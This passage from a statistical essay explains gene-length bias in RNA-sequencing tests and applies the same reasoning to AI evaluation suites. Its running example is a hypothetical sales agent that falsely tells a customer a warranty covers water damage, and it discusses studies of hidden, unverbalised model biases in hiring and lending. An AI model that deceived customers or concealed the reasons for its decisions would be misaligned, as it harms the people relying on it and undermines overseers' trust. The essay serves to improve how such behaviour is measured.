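Oshlack and Wakefield say that deeper sequencing (reading more fragments per sample) would detect more genes but would not affect the length bias, because the bias is relative between genes. That is true of the test statistic. More sequencing raises $c$ for both genes, and the long gene's ratio stays twice the short gene's. The share of genes flagged behaves differently because it can't go above 100%. For the two example genes, the powers are:

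| Sequencing depth | Power, short gene | Power, long gene | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 8% | 17% | 9 points |
| As in the example | 17% | 52% | 35 points |
| 4 times | 52% | 98% | 46 points |
| 16 times | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

As sequencing depth increases, the gap between how often long and short genes are flagged widens at first and then nearly closes. Oshlack and Wakefield's own data show it narrowing. They divided the liver and kidney genes measured on both platforms into thirds by expression level, using the microarray intensities so that length would not affect the grouping. The trend toward flagging longer genes more often was steeper among weakly expressed genes than in the whole dataset. It was flatter among highly expressed genes, though still significant, and they believe this is because nearly all of those genes had enough power to be flagged whatever their length.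 A highly expressed gene yields more fragments, which raises its power just as deeper sequencing would. So their claim about depth holds for p-values, which stayed higher for the shorter genes, but fails for the list of flagged genes once power is high.

Greater sequencing depth closes the gap only for changes of a given size, and shifts the bias to smaller ones. At 16 times the depth, when a gene's activity rises by about 10% rather than 50%, the power is again 17% for a short gene and 52% for a long one.

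An experiment on mice suggests that the gap is still widening at ordinary sequencing depths. *A comparison between whole transcript and 3’ RNA sequencing methods* (Ma, Fuqua and colleagues, 2019) used two methods to sequence liver RNA from three mice on an iron-loaded diet and three on a control diet. One was the usual method, and the other generates a single fragment from the end of each RNA transcript, so that length hardly affects the count. With 10 million reads (sequenced fragments) per sample, 1,982 transcripts differed significantly between the diets with the usual method and 1,157 with the end-only method, with 882 in common. Most of the longer ones were significant only with the usual method, while some short ones were significant only with the end-only method. With 1 million reads, the totals were 343 and 257. The usual method's lead grew from 33% to 71% as depth increased tenfold,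 although Ma and colleagues did not break the totals down by length at each depth.

### Pathways that look affected because their genes are long

Biologists usually go on to ask which biological functions are overrepresented in a list of genes, and the bias does the most damage at this step. Oshlack and Wakefield tested the liver and kidney data for overrepresented pathways, which are groups of genes that work together in some process, using only genes that both platforms measured. After correction for multiple testing, at a threshold of 0.1, they found four pathways in the microarray data. They found the same four and five more in the sequencing data. Three of those five were absent from the microarray results even before the correction: insulin signalling, lysine degradation and focal adhesion, which concerns how cells attach to their surroundings. Genes in the pathways found only in the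 sequencing data were significantly longer than average.

The three pathways may still be real findings. Sequencing may have detected real differences that the microarrays missed, and it had more power to do so where genes were long. But the usual overrepresentation test assumes that every gene is equally likely to be flagged if the pathway plays no special part. When long genes are flagged more often, a pathway full of them will appear overrepresented whether or not it plays a special part.

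Young and colleagues compared gene lengths across 7,873 functional categories and found many whose genes were unusually long or short. Their method, GOseq, adjusts the test for gene length, as does the logistic regression of Mi and colleagues.

### What happens when individuals vary

The Poisson model covers only the noise from counting fragments. Gene activity also varies between individual people or plants, and counting more fragments from each does not reduce that variation. Kimbrel, Di and colleagues (2011), in *RNA-Seq for Plant Pathogenic Bacteria*, raised this as an objection to the 2009 study. Researchers had not yet understood this variation well, and some of the datasets had no biological replicates (samples from separate organisms or cultures). Kimbrel and colleagues applied a test that allows for the variation to infected and mock-treated *Arabidopsis* plants, and saw no "substantial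 correlations" between length and differential expression. Their evidence came from one dataset, analysed for genes whose activity had increased, and they asked for further study of the "so-called 'length-bias' issue".

Yoon and Nam (2017), in *Gene dispersion is the key determinant of the read count bias*, supplied the explanation. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion and usually model it with a negative binomial distribution. For a gene with mean count $\mu$, the variance is

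$$\mu+\alpha\mu^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the gene's dispersion. Relative to the squared mean, this is $1/\mu+\alpha$. A longer RNA transcript has a larger $\mu$, which shrinks the first term, but $\alpha$ stays where it is. Yoon and Nam prove that the difference between two group means, divided by the sum of the groups' standard deviations, can never exceed $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, however long the gene. With $\alpha=0$ the square-root law returns.

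They estimated dispersion in ten datasets. Median dispersion ranged from 0.00013 to 0.0046 where laboratories had sequenced the same RNA repeatedly, from 0.018 to 0.127 for cell lines, and from 0.15 to 0.28 for samples from unrelated individuals. The table uses their variance formula to compare two genes whose expression rises by 50%, one with an RNA transcript four times as long as the other's. It gives the long gene's expected test statistic as a multiple of the short gene's, so 2 means the length bias is at full strength and 1 means there is none.

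| Dispersion | Typical source | Short gene goes from 10 to 15 fragments | Short gene goes from 100 to 150 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counting noise only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | Same RNA sequenced repeatedly | 1.96 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | Cell lines | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | Unrelated individuals | 1.12 | 1.01 |

The real data follow this pattern. In the three datasets of repeated measurements, Yoon and Nam found that the share of flagged genes rose with the fragment count under most of the testing methods they tried. In the four datasets from unrelated individuals, the share was largely independent of the count. Of the three cell-line datasets, two had low dispersion and a moderate bias, while the third had dispersion as high as in unrelated individuals and no clear bias. Six further comparisons from fruit flies gave very similar results. Sequencing depth did not explain the difference.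 When Yoon and Nam thinned two sets of cancer patients' data to the depth of the liver and kidney study, the scores stayed nearly even except at small counts.

This puts the early evidence in a different light. The liver and kidney data, which Oshlack and Wakefield used for both the expression-level split and the pathway analysis, were repeated measurements of the same samples. So were the brain data in which Bullard and colleagues ran their 250-base test. Both studies identified the cause correctly, but in the kind of data where its effect is largest. (Running one fixed model many times on one prompt also produces only counting noise.)

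High dispersion makes power more equal across genes mostly by lowering it. With seven samples per condition and only counting noise, power would be about 75% for the short gene that goes from 10 to 15 fragments and over 99% for the gene four times as long. At a dispersion of 0.2, these fall to about 29% and 35%. Length then makes little difference to power, but significant estimates will exaggerate the change considerably in both genes. Dispersion also differs between genes, so those that vary little between individuals are easier to flag as significant.

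Gene length can still matter with a negative binomial test. Mi and colleagues, three of whom also raised the *Arabidopsis* objection, simulated six samples per group with a dispersion pattern modelled on *Arabidopsis* data. They chose the truly changed genes at random, regardless of length. An analysis that ignored length still found too many overrepresented categories and favoured those with long genes.

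### A second length effect

A trend with gene length can also come from bias in the estimated changes in expression, not just from unequal power. Mandelboum, Manber and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, examined 35 human and mouse datasets with two to four replicates per condition. In 30 of them, gene length was correlated with the estimated change in expression, with a median correlation of 0.18. They then compared replicates of the same condition, where there is no biological difference of interest, and still found a correlation in nearly every dataset. For the pair of replicates with the strongest correlation in each dataset, the median was 0.22 and the highest was 0.67.

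Unequal power makes long genes easier to flag whether their activity goes up or down. Mandelboum and colleagues describe a different effect, in which long genes appear to move one way and short genes the other, with the direction varying at random between samples. They don't know its exact cause. Averaging over more replicates should weaken the effect, but none of the common normalisation methods removed it. It repeatedly produced false findings about groups of very short genes, such as those for ribosomal proteins, and groups of very long ones. Anyone who finds that flagged items differ from the rest in some technical property therefore needs to check whether that property affects the precision of the estimates or shifts the estimates themselves.

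### How general the bias is

Researchers still describe the original bias as a general feature of standard RNA sequencing. Mandelboum and colleagues call it well known, and Ma and colleagues give it as a reason for developing end-only methods. They are right about the mechanism, and none of the later studies disputes that more fragments mean less counting noise. However, Yoon and Nam's evidence suggests that the effect is small in studies of unrelated individuals at the usual depth, where the median gene has hundreds of fragments. It remains a concern for genes with fewer than a few tens of fragments and for cell lines or inbred animals with low dispersion. Yoon and Nam also expect some bias in single-cell data, where counts are extremely small, but say those data may need a different model of variance.

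Newer machines can avoid the cause by reading RNA transcripts without breaking them up. In *The long and the short of it*, the correlation between a gene's length and its measured expression was 0.035 with these long reads, compared with 0.20 in an earlier short-read study of the same type of cells. This comparison does not directly show which genes a significance test would flag.

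## Does the same bias appear in AI evaluation suites?

It very probably does, but no published study seems to have shown it as directly as Oshlack and Wakefield did in genomics, though the literature on AI evaluation is young and scattered. Oshlack and Wakefield found a trend with gene length and had microarray data suggesting that biology did not cause it. The case for the bias in AI rests on arithmetic, which applies to any set of tests, and on several studies of language models in which one or more of the conditions for the bias are present.

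Of the conditions that produce this bias, items that differ in detection power are the easiest to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measured how well MMLU questions separate strong models from weak ones by correlating the score on each question with the score on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one question and near zero or negative for two others. Reporting only significant results may be less common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16% of the benchmarks it reviewed did any statistical testing, so most had no significant results to select. Researchers can still pick out the items where scores changed most, which also selects on noise.

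### From fragments to runs

| RNA sequencing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Gene | Item |
| Fragment | Run, or a step within a run |
| Length of the RNA transcript | Number of steps in the task |
| Sequencing depth | Runs per item |
| Variation between individuals | Variation between wordings of the same scenario |
| Pathway | Category of items |

Evaluators, like biologists, also use the flagged list to draw conclusions about groups, such as whether an edit mostly affects financial scenarios or agent tasks. A category whose items have more runs, or more chances to misbehave in each run, can appear overrepresented for the same reason as a pathway full of long genes.

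If a researcher's claim is about a scenario in general, the counterpart to variation between individuals is variation between the many ways she could have worded the prompt. More runs of one wording don't reduce that variation. If her claim is about one exact prompt, the only noise is counting noise, and more runs always help.

### Tasks of 10 and 100 steps

An agent task gives the model many chances to misbehave in a single run, much as a long RNA transcript yields many fragments. Suppose that the model has a 0.5% chance of misleading the customer at each step, that the added sentence doubles this chance to 1%, and that the steps are independent. The researcher counts a run as deceptive if at least one step is misleading. For a task with $L$ steps and a per-step chance $q$, the rate of deceptive runs is

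$$1-(1-q)^L$$

The sentence raises this rate from 4.9% to 9.6% for 10-step tasks and from 39% to 63% for 100-step tasks. With 30 runs per condition, the power is about 11% for the short tasks and 48% for the long ones. In a suite with 30 tasks of each kind, she can expect to flag about 3 short tasks and 14 long ones, even though the sentence has the same effect on every step of every task.

These figures come from the normal approximation, which overstates the power for short tasks. Fisher's exact test gives about 2% power for them and 36% for the long ones. A short task needs at least 6 deceptive runs against none to reach significance under this test, an observed rise of 20 points when the true rise is under 5.

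In RNA sequencing, flagging more long transcripts was clearly a bias, because biologists want to know how many copies of a transcript a cell contains, and its length is irrelevant to that. In an AI evaluation, whether flagging more long tasks is a bias depends on the quantity of interest. Someone who deploys the agent may care how often a whole task includes a lie, and on that measure the long tasks did change more, by 24 points compared with 5 for the short ones. But the list will mislead someone who wants to know how strongly the sentence affects the model's choices, because the per-step effect is identical in long and short tasks. The list alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

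### Where the comparison breaks down

If the researcher scores each whole run as deceptive or not, the result is a rate, which, unlike a fragment count, cannot exceed 100%. Longer tasks therefore become easier to flag only up to a point. The table compares this scoring with a count of every misleading step, again with 30 runs per condition.

| Steps per task | Deceptive runs before | Deceptive runs after | Power, whole runs scored | Power, every misleading step counted |
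|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 11% | 11% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 58% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | under 1% | nearly 100% |

At 1,000 steps, almost every run includes a lie with or without the sentence, so checking whether a run includes a lie can't detect a doubling of the per-step rate. The last column follows the square-root law from RNA sequencing, but it assumes that the steps are independent. A model that has told one lie may tell more to support it, so that some runs contain many lies and most contain none. If the per-step chance varied between runs with a standard deviation equal to its mean, power would fall to 64% for 1,000-step tasks and from 61% to 38% for 100-step tasks. As with biological variation in RNA sequencing, making tasks longer would eventually stop increasing power.

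Evaluators also choose the number of runs, whereas biologists cannot choose the length of a gene. If the researcher gave every task the same total number of steps, she could run each 10-step task 300 times instead of 30. Its power would then be about 60%, against 48% for the 100-step task, and the short tasks would dominate the list. With equal numbers of runs, the bias in this example favours the long tasks instead, so its direction depends on how she divides steps among tasks.

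A more serious difference is that a longer task may change the model's behaviour. Fragments from any part of an RNA molecule are evidence of the same abundance. But step 90 of a sales task differs from step 5, because by then the customer may have objected and the model may have earlier statements to defend. If long tasks are flagged more often, the reason may be that the added sentence has a larger effect late in a task. Bullard and colleagues could equalize their genes by analysing 250 random bases from each. An evaluator who scores only the first ten steps of every task also equalizes the opportunities for detection, but may discard the steps where the effect occurs.

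Suites are also much smaller than genomes. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 500 general-knowledge questions, including 180 on science, 6 on law and 4 on military science. Mean accuracy rose by 0.6 points on science and 24 points on law, and fell by 27.5 points on military science. Each model answered every question 50 times, so chance error in the military science figure is at most about 5 points, and GPT-5.5 did do worse on those four questions. But four questions are too few to support a claim about military science as a whole. A genomics researcher can look for a trend across thousands of genes, but an evaluator with 60 items may miss one that exists.

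### Exam questions that changed between model versions

Cacioli's study, published in April 2026, is a good place to look for the bias because it flags individual items. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with 500 questions from each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, and Cacioli wanted to know which questions accounted for these small gains.

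Cacioli set aside questions at the floor or ceiling, which left 952 for Llama and 652 for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute change in Llama's accuracy was 0.31 across the remaining questions and 0.56 across the flagged ones. For Qwen, the averages were 0.67 and 0.77. A significance filter would produce such a gap, but so would a perfect test that picked out the questions with the largest true changes, so the gap alone does not prove that the flagged changes are exaggerated.

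Many of the changes must be real. If accuracy on a question stayed at 50%, where chance produces the largest differences, two sets of ten answers would differ in accuracy by 0.18 on average. The observed average differences are well above that, especially for Qwen. It is less clear whether the flags identify the right items.

Cacioli borrowed the test from clinical psychology, where therapists use the "reliable change index" to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. It takes the standard error of one version's scores to be

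$$SD\times\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $SD$ is the spread of accuracies across all questions and $r$ is the reliability, estimated by comparing one half of the ten answers with the other half. The errors for the two versions are then combined, and the result applies to every question. For Llama this gives 0.085 and a cutoff of 0.167.

The average is too low because it includes the questions at the floor and ceiling, which show no noise and which Cacioli then excludes. If all the noise comes from the 952 remaining Llama questions, their average standard error is about 0.12 and the cutoff should be about 0.24. Even that is too low for a question with 50% accuracy, which has a standard error of 0.22 and would usually have a cutoff of 0.44.

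Accuracy changes in steps of one tenth, so the cutoff of 0.167 means a difference of at least two correct answers out of ten. The table shows how often differences of at least two and at least three would occur by chance alone.

| True accuracy in both versions | Differ by 2 or more answers | Differ by 3 or more answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 24% | 6% |
| 30% or 70% | 46% | 22% |
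| 50% | 50% | 26% |

Here the false-positive rate depends on the item, unlike in RNA sequencing, where a valid test has the same false-positive rate for every gene and only the power varies. The effect on the list of flagged items is similar, since questions of medium difficulty will be overrepresented whether or not they changed more than other questions.

Cacioli acknowledges that using a single noise figure is a limitation, but replies that a preregistered analysis with separate figures for each difficulty level found even more change, which suggests that the main analysis was conservative. This reply addresses the total number of flags, which isn't the main problem. Separate figures would lower the cutoff for questions with accuracy near 0% or 100% and raise it for those in the middle. About two-thirds of the analysable Llama questions had an initial accuracy of at most 20% or at least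 80%, so the total could easily rise while many of the original flags disappeared.

The number of flagged Llama questions is also unclear. One set of figures gives 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 in total, while others give 426. The average change of 0.56 fits only 426, because 591 changes of that average size would add up to about 331, more than the total of about 295 for all 952 questions. The breakdown by difficulty also fits only 426, because with 591 the number flagged in the middle range would exceed the number of questions in it. The other 165 questions may have differed by exactly two answers and been counted in only one of the totals, but Cacioli does not reconcile the two. Even under the stricter rule, which would exclude those 165, an unchanged question at 50% would be flagged about a quarter of the time.

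Cacioli's permutation check doesn't resolve this. With shuffled version labels, it gave 229 improvements for Llama, almost exactly what one gets by tossing a coin for each of the 426 flagged questions to decide whether it improved or deteriorated. The same calculation with 560 flagged Qwen questions gives 299, which is Cacioli's figure for Qwen. Apparently the shuffling swapped all ten answers of one version with all ten of the other, which reverses the direction of a change but not its size. The check therefore tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not how many questions noise would flag. Of the 426 Llama questions, 220 improved and 206 deteriorated, and neither count exceeds 229.

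Cacioli then compares the flagged questions by subject, a step that corresponds to pathway analysis in genomics. Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law. Cacioli argues that regression towards the middle of the accuracy range would affect the same subjects in both families. That holds only if each subject has a similar mix of easy and hard questions for both families. If Llama 3 had near-perfect accuracy on more physics questions than Qwen 2.5 did, Llama's physics accuracy had more room to fall. The subject comparison may be right, but it has the same weakness that led genomics researchers to adjust their pathway tests for gene length.

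Xu and Wu avoid most of these problems. They test each item separately with Fisher's exact test, limit the expected share of false positives, and flag only observed changes of at least 20 points. Their permutation check shuffles individual answers and repeats the whole procedure to measure how many flags noise would produce. The 95th percentile of that number was zero in all nine comparisons, while the real data had 457 flags among 2,700 pairs of an item and an upgrade.

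Valid tests can still have more power on some items than on others. When Xu and Wu lowered the 20-point requirement to 15 points, the share of flagged items rose by no more than 3 percentage points, and lowering it further to 10 changed nothing in eight of the nine comparisons. With 50 runs, changes between 10 and 15 points were evidently almost impossible to establish, even when the requirement allowed them. The share of flagged items also tended to rise with the share of items with middling accuracy. In screening, 43% of the general-knowledge items, 57% of the instruction-following items and 70% of the mathematics items had middling accuracy for at least one model. The flagged shares, in the same order, were 13%, 20% and 23% in the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and 12%, 20% and 24% in the next upgrade. The direct comparison of the oldest and newest models did not follow this order, as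 only 15% of the mathematics items were flagged. Unequal detectability would produce the overall tendency, but items that neither model always gets right or always gets wrong may also truly change more.

### Hidden biases in hiring, lending and admissions

A different kind of study tests many possible influences on a model and reports those that reach significance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (February 2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for attributes that affect a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. One language model proposed attributes that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone, and another wrote two versions of each application that differed in the attribute being tested. Each attribute, tested across many applications, is the equivalent of a test item.

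The pipeline began with about 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage, usually for four to six stages. It stopped early if the evidence passed a very strict threshold, and dropped an attribute if it had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. It also dropped attributes that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. A Bonferroni correction for the 30 to 190 attributes tested per model set the significance level between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

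The pipeline reported 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect of about 4 to 5 points for 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of applications. The average reported bias is smaller than the effects the study was designed to detect reliably, which suggests that the reported sizes may be too large.

The calculation assumes that 20% of decisions flip between the two versions, but the true share varies. This share affects power because the test compares the number of flips in each direction. With 1,600 pairs and a significance level of 0.001, the test would detect a true net shift of 3 points 98% of the time if 5% of decisions flip, but only 27% of the time if 20% do. Significant estimates would average about 3.0 points in the first case and 4.4 in the second. An attribute that flips many decisions in both directions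 is therefore less likely to be reported, and its effect looks larger when it is. The published p-values for five of the examples imply that about 8% to 16% of decisions flipped. At 10%, the minimum detectable effect for 1,500 pairs is about 3.4 points, so exaggeration is probably modest for many of the reported biases.

The corrections used by Arcuschin and colleagues suppress borderline detections, so the *number* of biases they report is a lower bound. The same suppression inflates the average size of the reported biases, as any stricter threshold does, so it doesn't support their claim that the effect sizes should be read as lower bounds. Stopping tests early can add to the inflation. In the published tables, the biases that triggered early stopping average 3.8 points and the others 2.7, although a larger true bias would also be more likely to stop a test early.

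All 52 biases passed a test much stricter than the 95% level, but only 35 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This is probably because the intervals were calculated as if the two versions of an application were unrelated. For one model's preference for applicants from minority religions, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, although the p-value is below one in a million. An interval that accounted for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The published intervals are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the other 17 biases as noise. Every reported gender bias favoured women and every reported race or ethnicity bias favoured the minority group, which is further evidence that most of the findings are real.

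The tables show signs of the filter. The smallest reported bias is 1.5 points for loans (2,500 applications), 2.6 for admissions (1,500), and 2.7 for hiring (1,336). Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the smallest detections to larger samples or less stringent corrections. A reader who compared the tasks would find the weakest biases in lending, partly because biases that small would rarely appear in the other two tables. This evidence is only suggestive, because the true effects are unknown.

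Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Grok 4.1 Fast has few entries in the tables, but it discusses demographic details far more often than the other models. Of 30 biases reported for the others, the pipeline excluded 10 for Grok because it mentioned the attribute and 17 because the effect was not significant. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that Grok's short list therefore partly reflects what the pipeline was built to report.

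### Effects of any edit at all

A significant difference on an item means that the model behaves differently after the edit, but not necessarily because of the edit's content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant, and an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased a sentence, altering about as many words, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

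They then repeated part of an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. They measured the change in five ways, which made 120 tests. Only 5 tests remained significant after a Bonferroni correction when they used a paraphrase of matching size as the baseline. All five came from 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, both with the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language.

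Yang and colleagues explain this by the model's general sensitivity to any change in wording. Their result isn't evidence that items differ in that sensitivity, but if they do, lists of flagged items have a further problem. If the model is about as likely to deceive as not in some sales scenarios, almost any added sentence could change its behaviour there. The researcher would flag those scenarios and wrongly conclude that sales pressure causes deception in them, when a sentence about the weather might have had the same effect.

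The study also shows why more runs alone can't establish that an edit had a specific effect. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits only with the model's run-to-run variation, 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded it, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with the paraphrase baseline. However, a test with 100 descriptions has little power. With about 10% of answers flipping under a paraphrase, an edit would have to flip roughly 15 percentage points more to have a good chance of significance, so the other 115 results do not establish that the edits had no specific effect.

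One simulation in the study shows unequal detection power. Yang and colleagues took the smaller model's real outputs and added artificial effects of known size. On the question of whether the patient needed tests or a referral, the model had answered yes in 99 of 100 cases. Two of the measures, which use only the final yes-or-no answers, never detected an effect of any size on this question. Two others, which compare the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, kept their power. A researcher who used only the answers to list the affected questions would always have left this one out. The simulation does not measure how such an omission affects conclusions about a whole suite.

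### The closest evidence for the whole bias

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) publishes all its results, not only the significant ones, so we can see what the filter would do to a real comparison. The study tested whether 25 grading models keep the same verdict on four tasks when their instructions are reworded. To allow for ordinary randomness, it measured how often each grader's verdicts matched across two wordings, then subtracted how often they matched when the instructions were identical. It excluded results where verdicts on identical instructions matched less than 90% of the time, which left 87 combinations of grader and task.

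In 36 of these 87 combinations, the estimated effect was smaller than the combination's own minimum detectable effect. This happened in 0 of the 19 combinations where graders rated a summary's coherence, and in 13 of the 20 where they chose the better of two responses. After a correction for multiple testing, 68 of the 87 results were significant. Since only 51 results were at least as large as their minimum detectable effect, at least 17 of the significant ones were below it, where exaggeration is most likely.

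Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid the significance filter by basing their main claims on averages over all the graders in each task. A reader can also average their published results over only the graders whose own confidence interval excludes zero.

| Task | Average loss of agreement, all graders | Graders with an interval excluding zero | Average loss, those graders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 18.1 points | 19 of 19 | 18.1 points |
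| Factual accuracy | 5.7 points | 20 of 24 | 6.5 points |
| Preferred response | 4.5 points | 11 of 20 | about 7 points |
| Relevant passage | 3.4 points | 16 of 24 | 5.0 points |

The filter leaves the coherence result unchanged, raises the figure for preferred responses by about half, and narrowly reverses the order of factual accuracy and preferred responses. The preference task had only 130 items, compared with 250 for factual accuracy, which is one reason fewer of its effects reached significance. The filter therefore distorts a comparison between categories in real evaluation data, but this isn't a pure case of unequal detectability, because the graders truly differ and the coherence effects are easy to detect mainly because they are large.

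Planting effects of known size would make a cleaner test. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this in audits that look for combinations of personal attributes that a model treats differently. Two variants of published flagging rules produced false positives in every dataset with no planted effect, and only about 1 in 100 of their flags was correct. On real answers, they flagged hundreds of combinations per model, few of which the paper's own test also flagged. These results show that the flagged list depends heavily on the statistical rule, but not whether a single rule would detect a planted effect of constant size more often in some kinds of item than in others.

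Xu and Wu have released data that could be used for such a test, with 50 answers from each of three models to each of 900 items. Someone could draw ten answers per model for each item, flag the items that seem to have changed, and compare them with the changes measured on the remaining 40 answers. Repeating this for different kinds of item would show which changes the filter misses and how much it exaggerates the rest. Xu and Wu tried only the extreme case of one answer per model, which detected none of their 457 changes.

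## Do findings from individual model transcripts hold for a whole suite?

Some findings hold for the whole suite, but the transcripts alone can't show which ones. Researchers usually study a transcript closely because something striking happened in it, and an effect found there may be rare or reversed in the rest of the suite. A careful study of one transcript can still prove that an effect exists, which is enough to answer some safety questions.

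### Editing one case and running it again

The sales researcher might start from a transcript in which the assistant falsely told a customer that a warranty covers water damage. She suspects that the prompt's sentence about the monthly target caused this, so she resamples responses to the original prompt and to a version without that sentence. If the model misleads the customer in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence raises the rate by 50 percentage points in this scenario.

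She can also edit the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. She keeps the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, changes or removes that sentence, and lets the model continue from there many times. The result applies only to that prompt and that opening, which the model might rarely produce. An edit at step 40 of an agent task is similarly narrow, because the first 39 steps stay fixed.

### Three different claims

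After finding the 50-point effect, she might claim that the sentence increases deception in this scenario, that it does so in many scenarios, or that it raises the suite's average. More runs of this scenario can settle only the first claim. The other two need evidence from other items, and neither implies the other.

| True effects in a suite of 100 items | Items affected | Change in the suite average |
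|---|---|---|
| Rise of 50 points on 2 items, no effect on the rest | 2% | 1 point |
| Rise of 50 points on 20 items, no effect on the rest | 20% | 10 points |
| Rise of 10 points on every item | 100% | 10 points |
| Rise of 20 points on half, fall of 20 points on the other half | 100% | 0 points |

The sentence has a real effect on at least one item in each of the four suites. Her result rules out the last two suites, where no item rises by 50 points. It fits the first two equally well, even though the suite average moves ten times as much in the second as in the first.

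### How many items, and how many runs of each?

Suppose she tests $m$ items drawn at random, with $n$ runs per condition on each. The true effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the between-item variation. Chance error adds the square of the item's standard error, $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is about 0.5 when the rates are near 50%. Averaging over $m$ items divides both by $m$, so the variance of the average effect is

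$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

More runs per item reduce only the second term. In the table, $\tau$ is 15 points and she can do at most 2,000 runs per condition in total.

| Items | Runs per condition on each | Standard error for one item's effect | Standard error for the average effect on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.6 points | 15.1 points |
| 4 | 500 | 3.2 points | 7.7 points |
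| 20 | 100 | 7.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 15.8 points | 2.2 points |

With 4 items, she can measure each effect well but knows little about the average. The usual 95% interval for the average would be about plus or minus 24 points, because she also has to estimate how much the effects vary between items from only four numbers. With 100 items, the interval is about plus or minus 4 points, but she can say very little about any single item.

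The gap depends on $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 5 points instead of 15, the standard errors would be 3.0 points with 4 items and 1.7 with 100, so a few cases would represent the suite fairly well. But a handful of cases is too few to show that $\tau$ is small.

She could object that her claim concerns only her own suite, not every scenario that someone might write. That is a good objection if she tests all 100 items, because the first term then disappears and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. But if she tests a random 4 of the 100, the first term is only multiplied by $1-4/100$, and the standard error is still 7.5 points.

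### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. The statistical analyses treated the people as a sample but the words as the whole language, an error Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that when conclusions are meant to cover all the stimuli a researcher could have used, the stimuli in the experiment are a random sample of them. Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument to other features of experiments that researchers wrongly treat as fixed.

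Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. In the sales example, if the sentence had no average effect across all possible scenarios and she ignored between-item variation, she would get a "significant" average 69% of the time with 4 items run 500 times each, and 16% of the time with 100 items run 20 times each.

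Brain-imaging researchers would hesitate to compare two groups of five highly variable people, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many of them compare similarly small sets of highly variable stimuli. A study of five model transcripts has the same weakness, even if it includes thousands of runs.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies this argument to language-model studies that take one output per prompt, and warns that they may mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random samples, so its estimates apply to every item and prompt that could have been drawn. It treats the model as fixed because evaluators usually choose a model deliberately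 and don't want to generalise to others.

A statistical model can include items and still leave out how the effect varies between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives example code with a "random intercept" for each item, which lets base rates differ between items. It advises adding "random slopes", which let the *effect* differ, if the condition varies within items. The condition always varies within items in a prompt-edit experiment, because every item is run with and without the edit. Leaving out the slopes means assuming that $\tau$ is zero.

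The workflow also recommends a simpler method, analysing paired differences. The researcher calculates the effect on each item, then divides the standard deviation of those effects by $\sqrt{m}$ to get a standard error that includes between-item variation. In the 100-item design, the standard deviation would be about 22 points, which gives the 2.2 points in the table.

### Chosen cases are not typical cases

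These formulas assume that she picks items at random. If she picks the scenario with the largest estimated effect, new runs will correct the exaggerated estimate, but the scenario still won't be typical of the suite. If true effects in a 100-item suite average 5 points with a standard deviation of 15, the largest true effect will be around 43 points. However many times she reruns that item, her estimate will stay close to 43 points, far above the suite average of 5.

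*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses how psychologists choose stimuli from a larger pool, one kind of flexibility that can produce false findings. Selecting cases because they show a striking behaviour is a more open version of the same choice. It does no harm if the claim covers only those cases.

### CHIVE: thousands of selected cases

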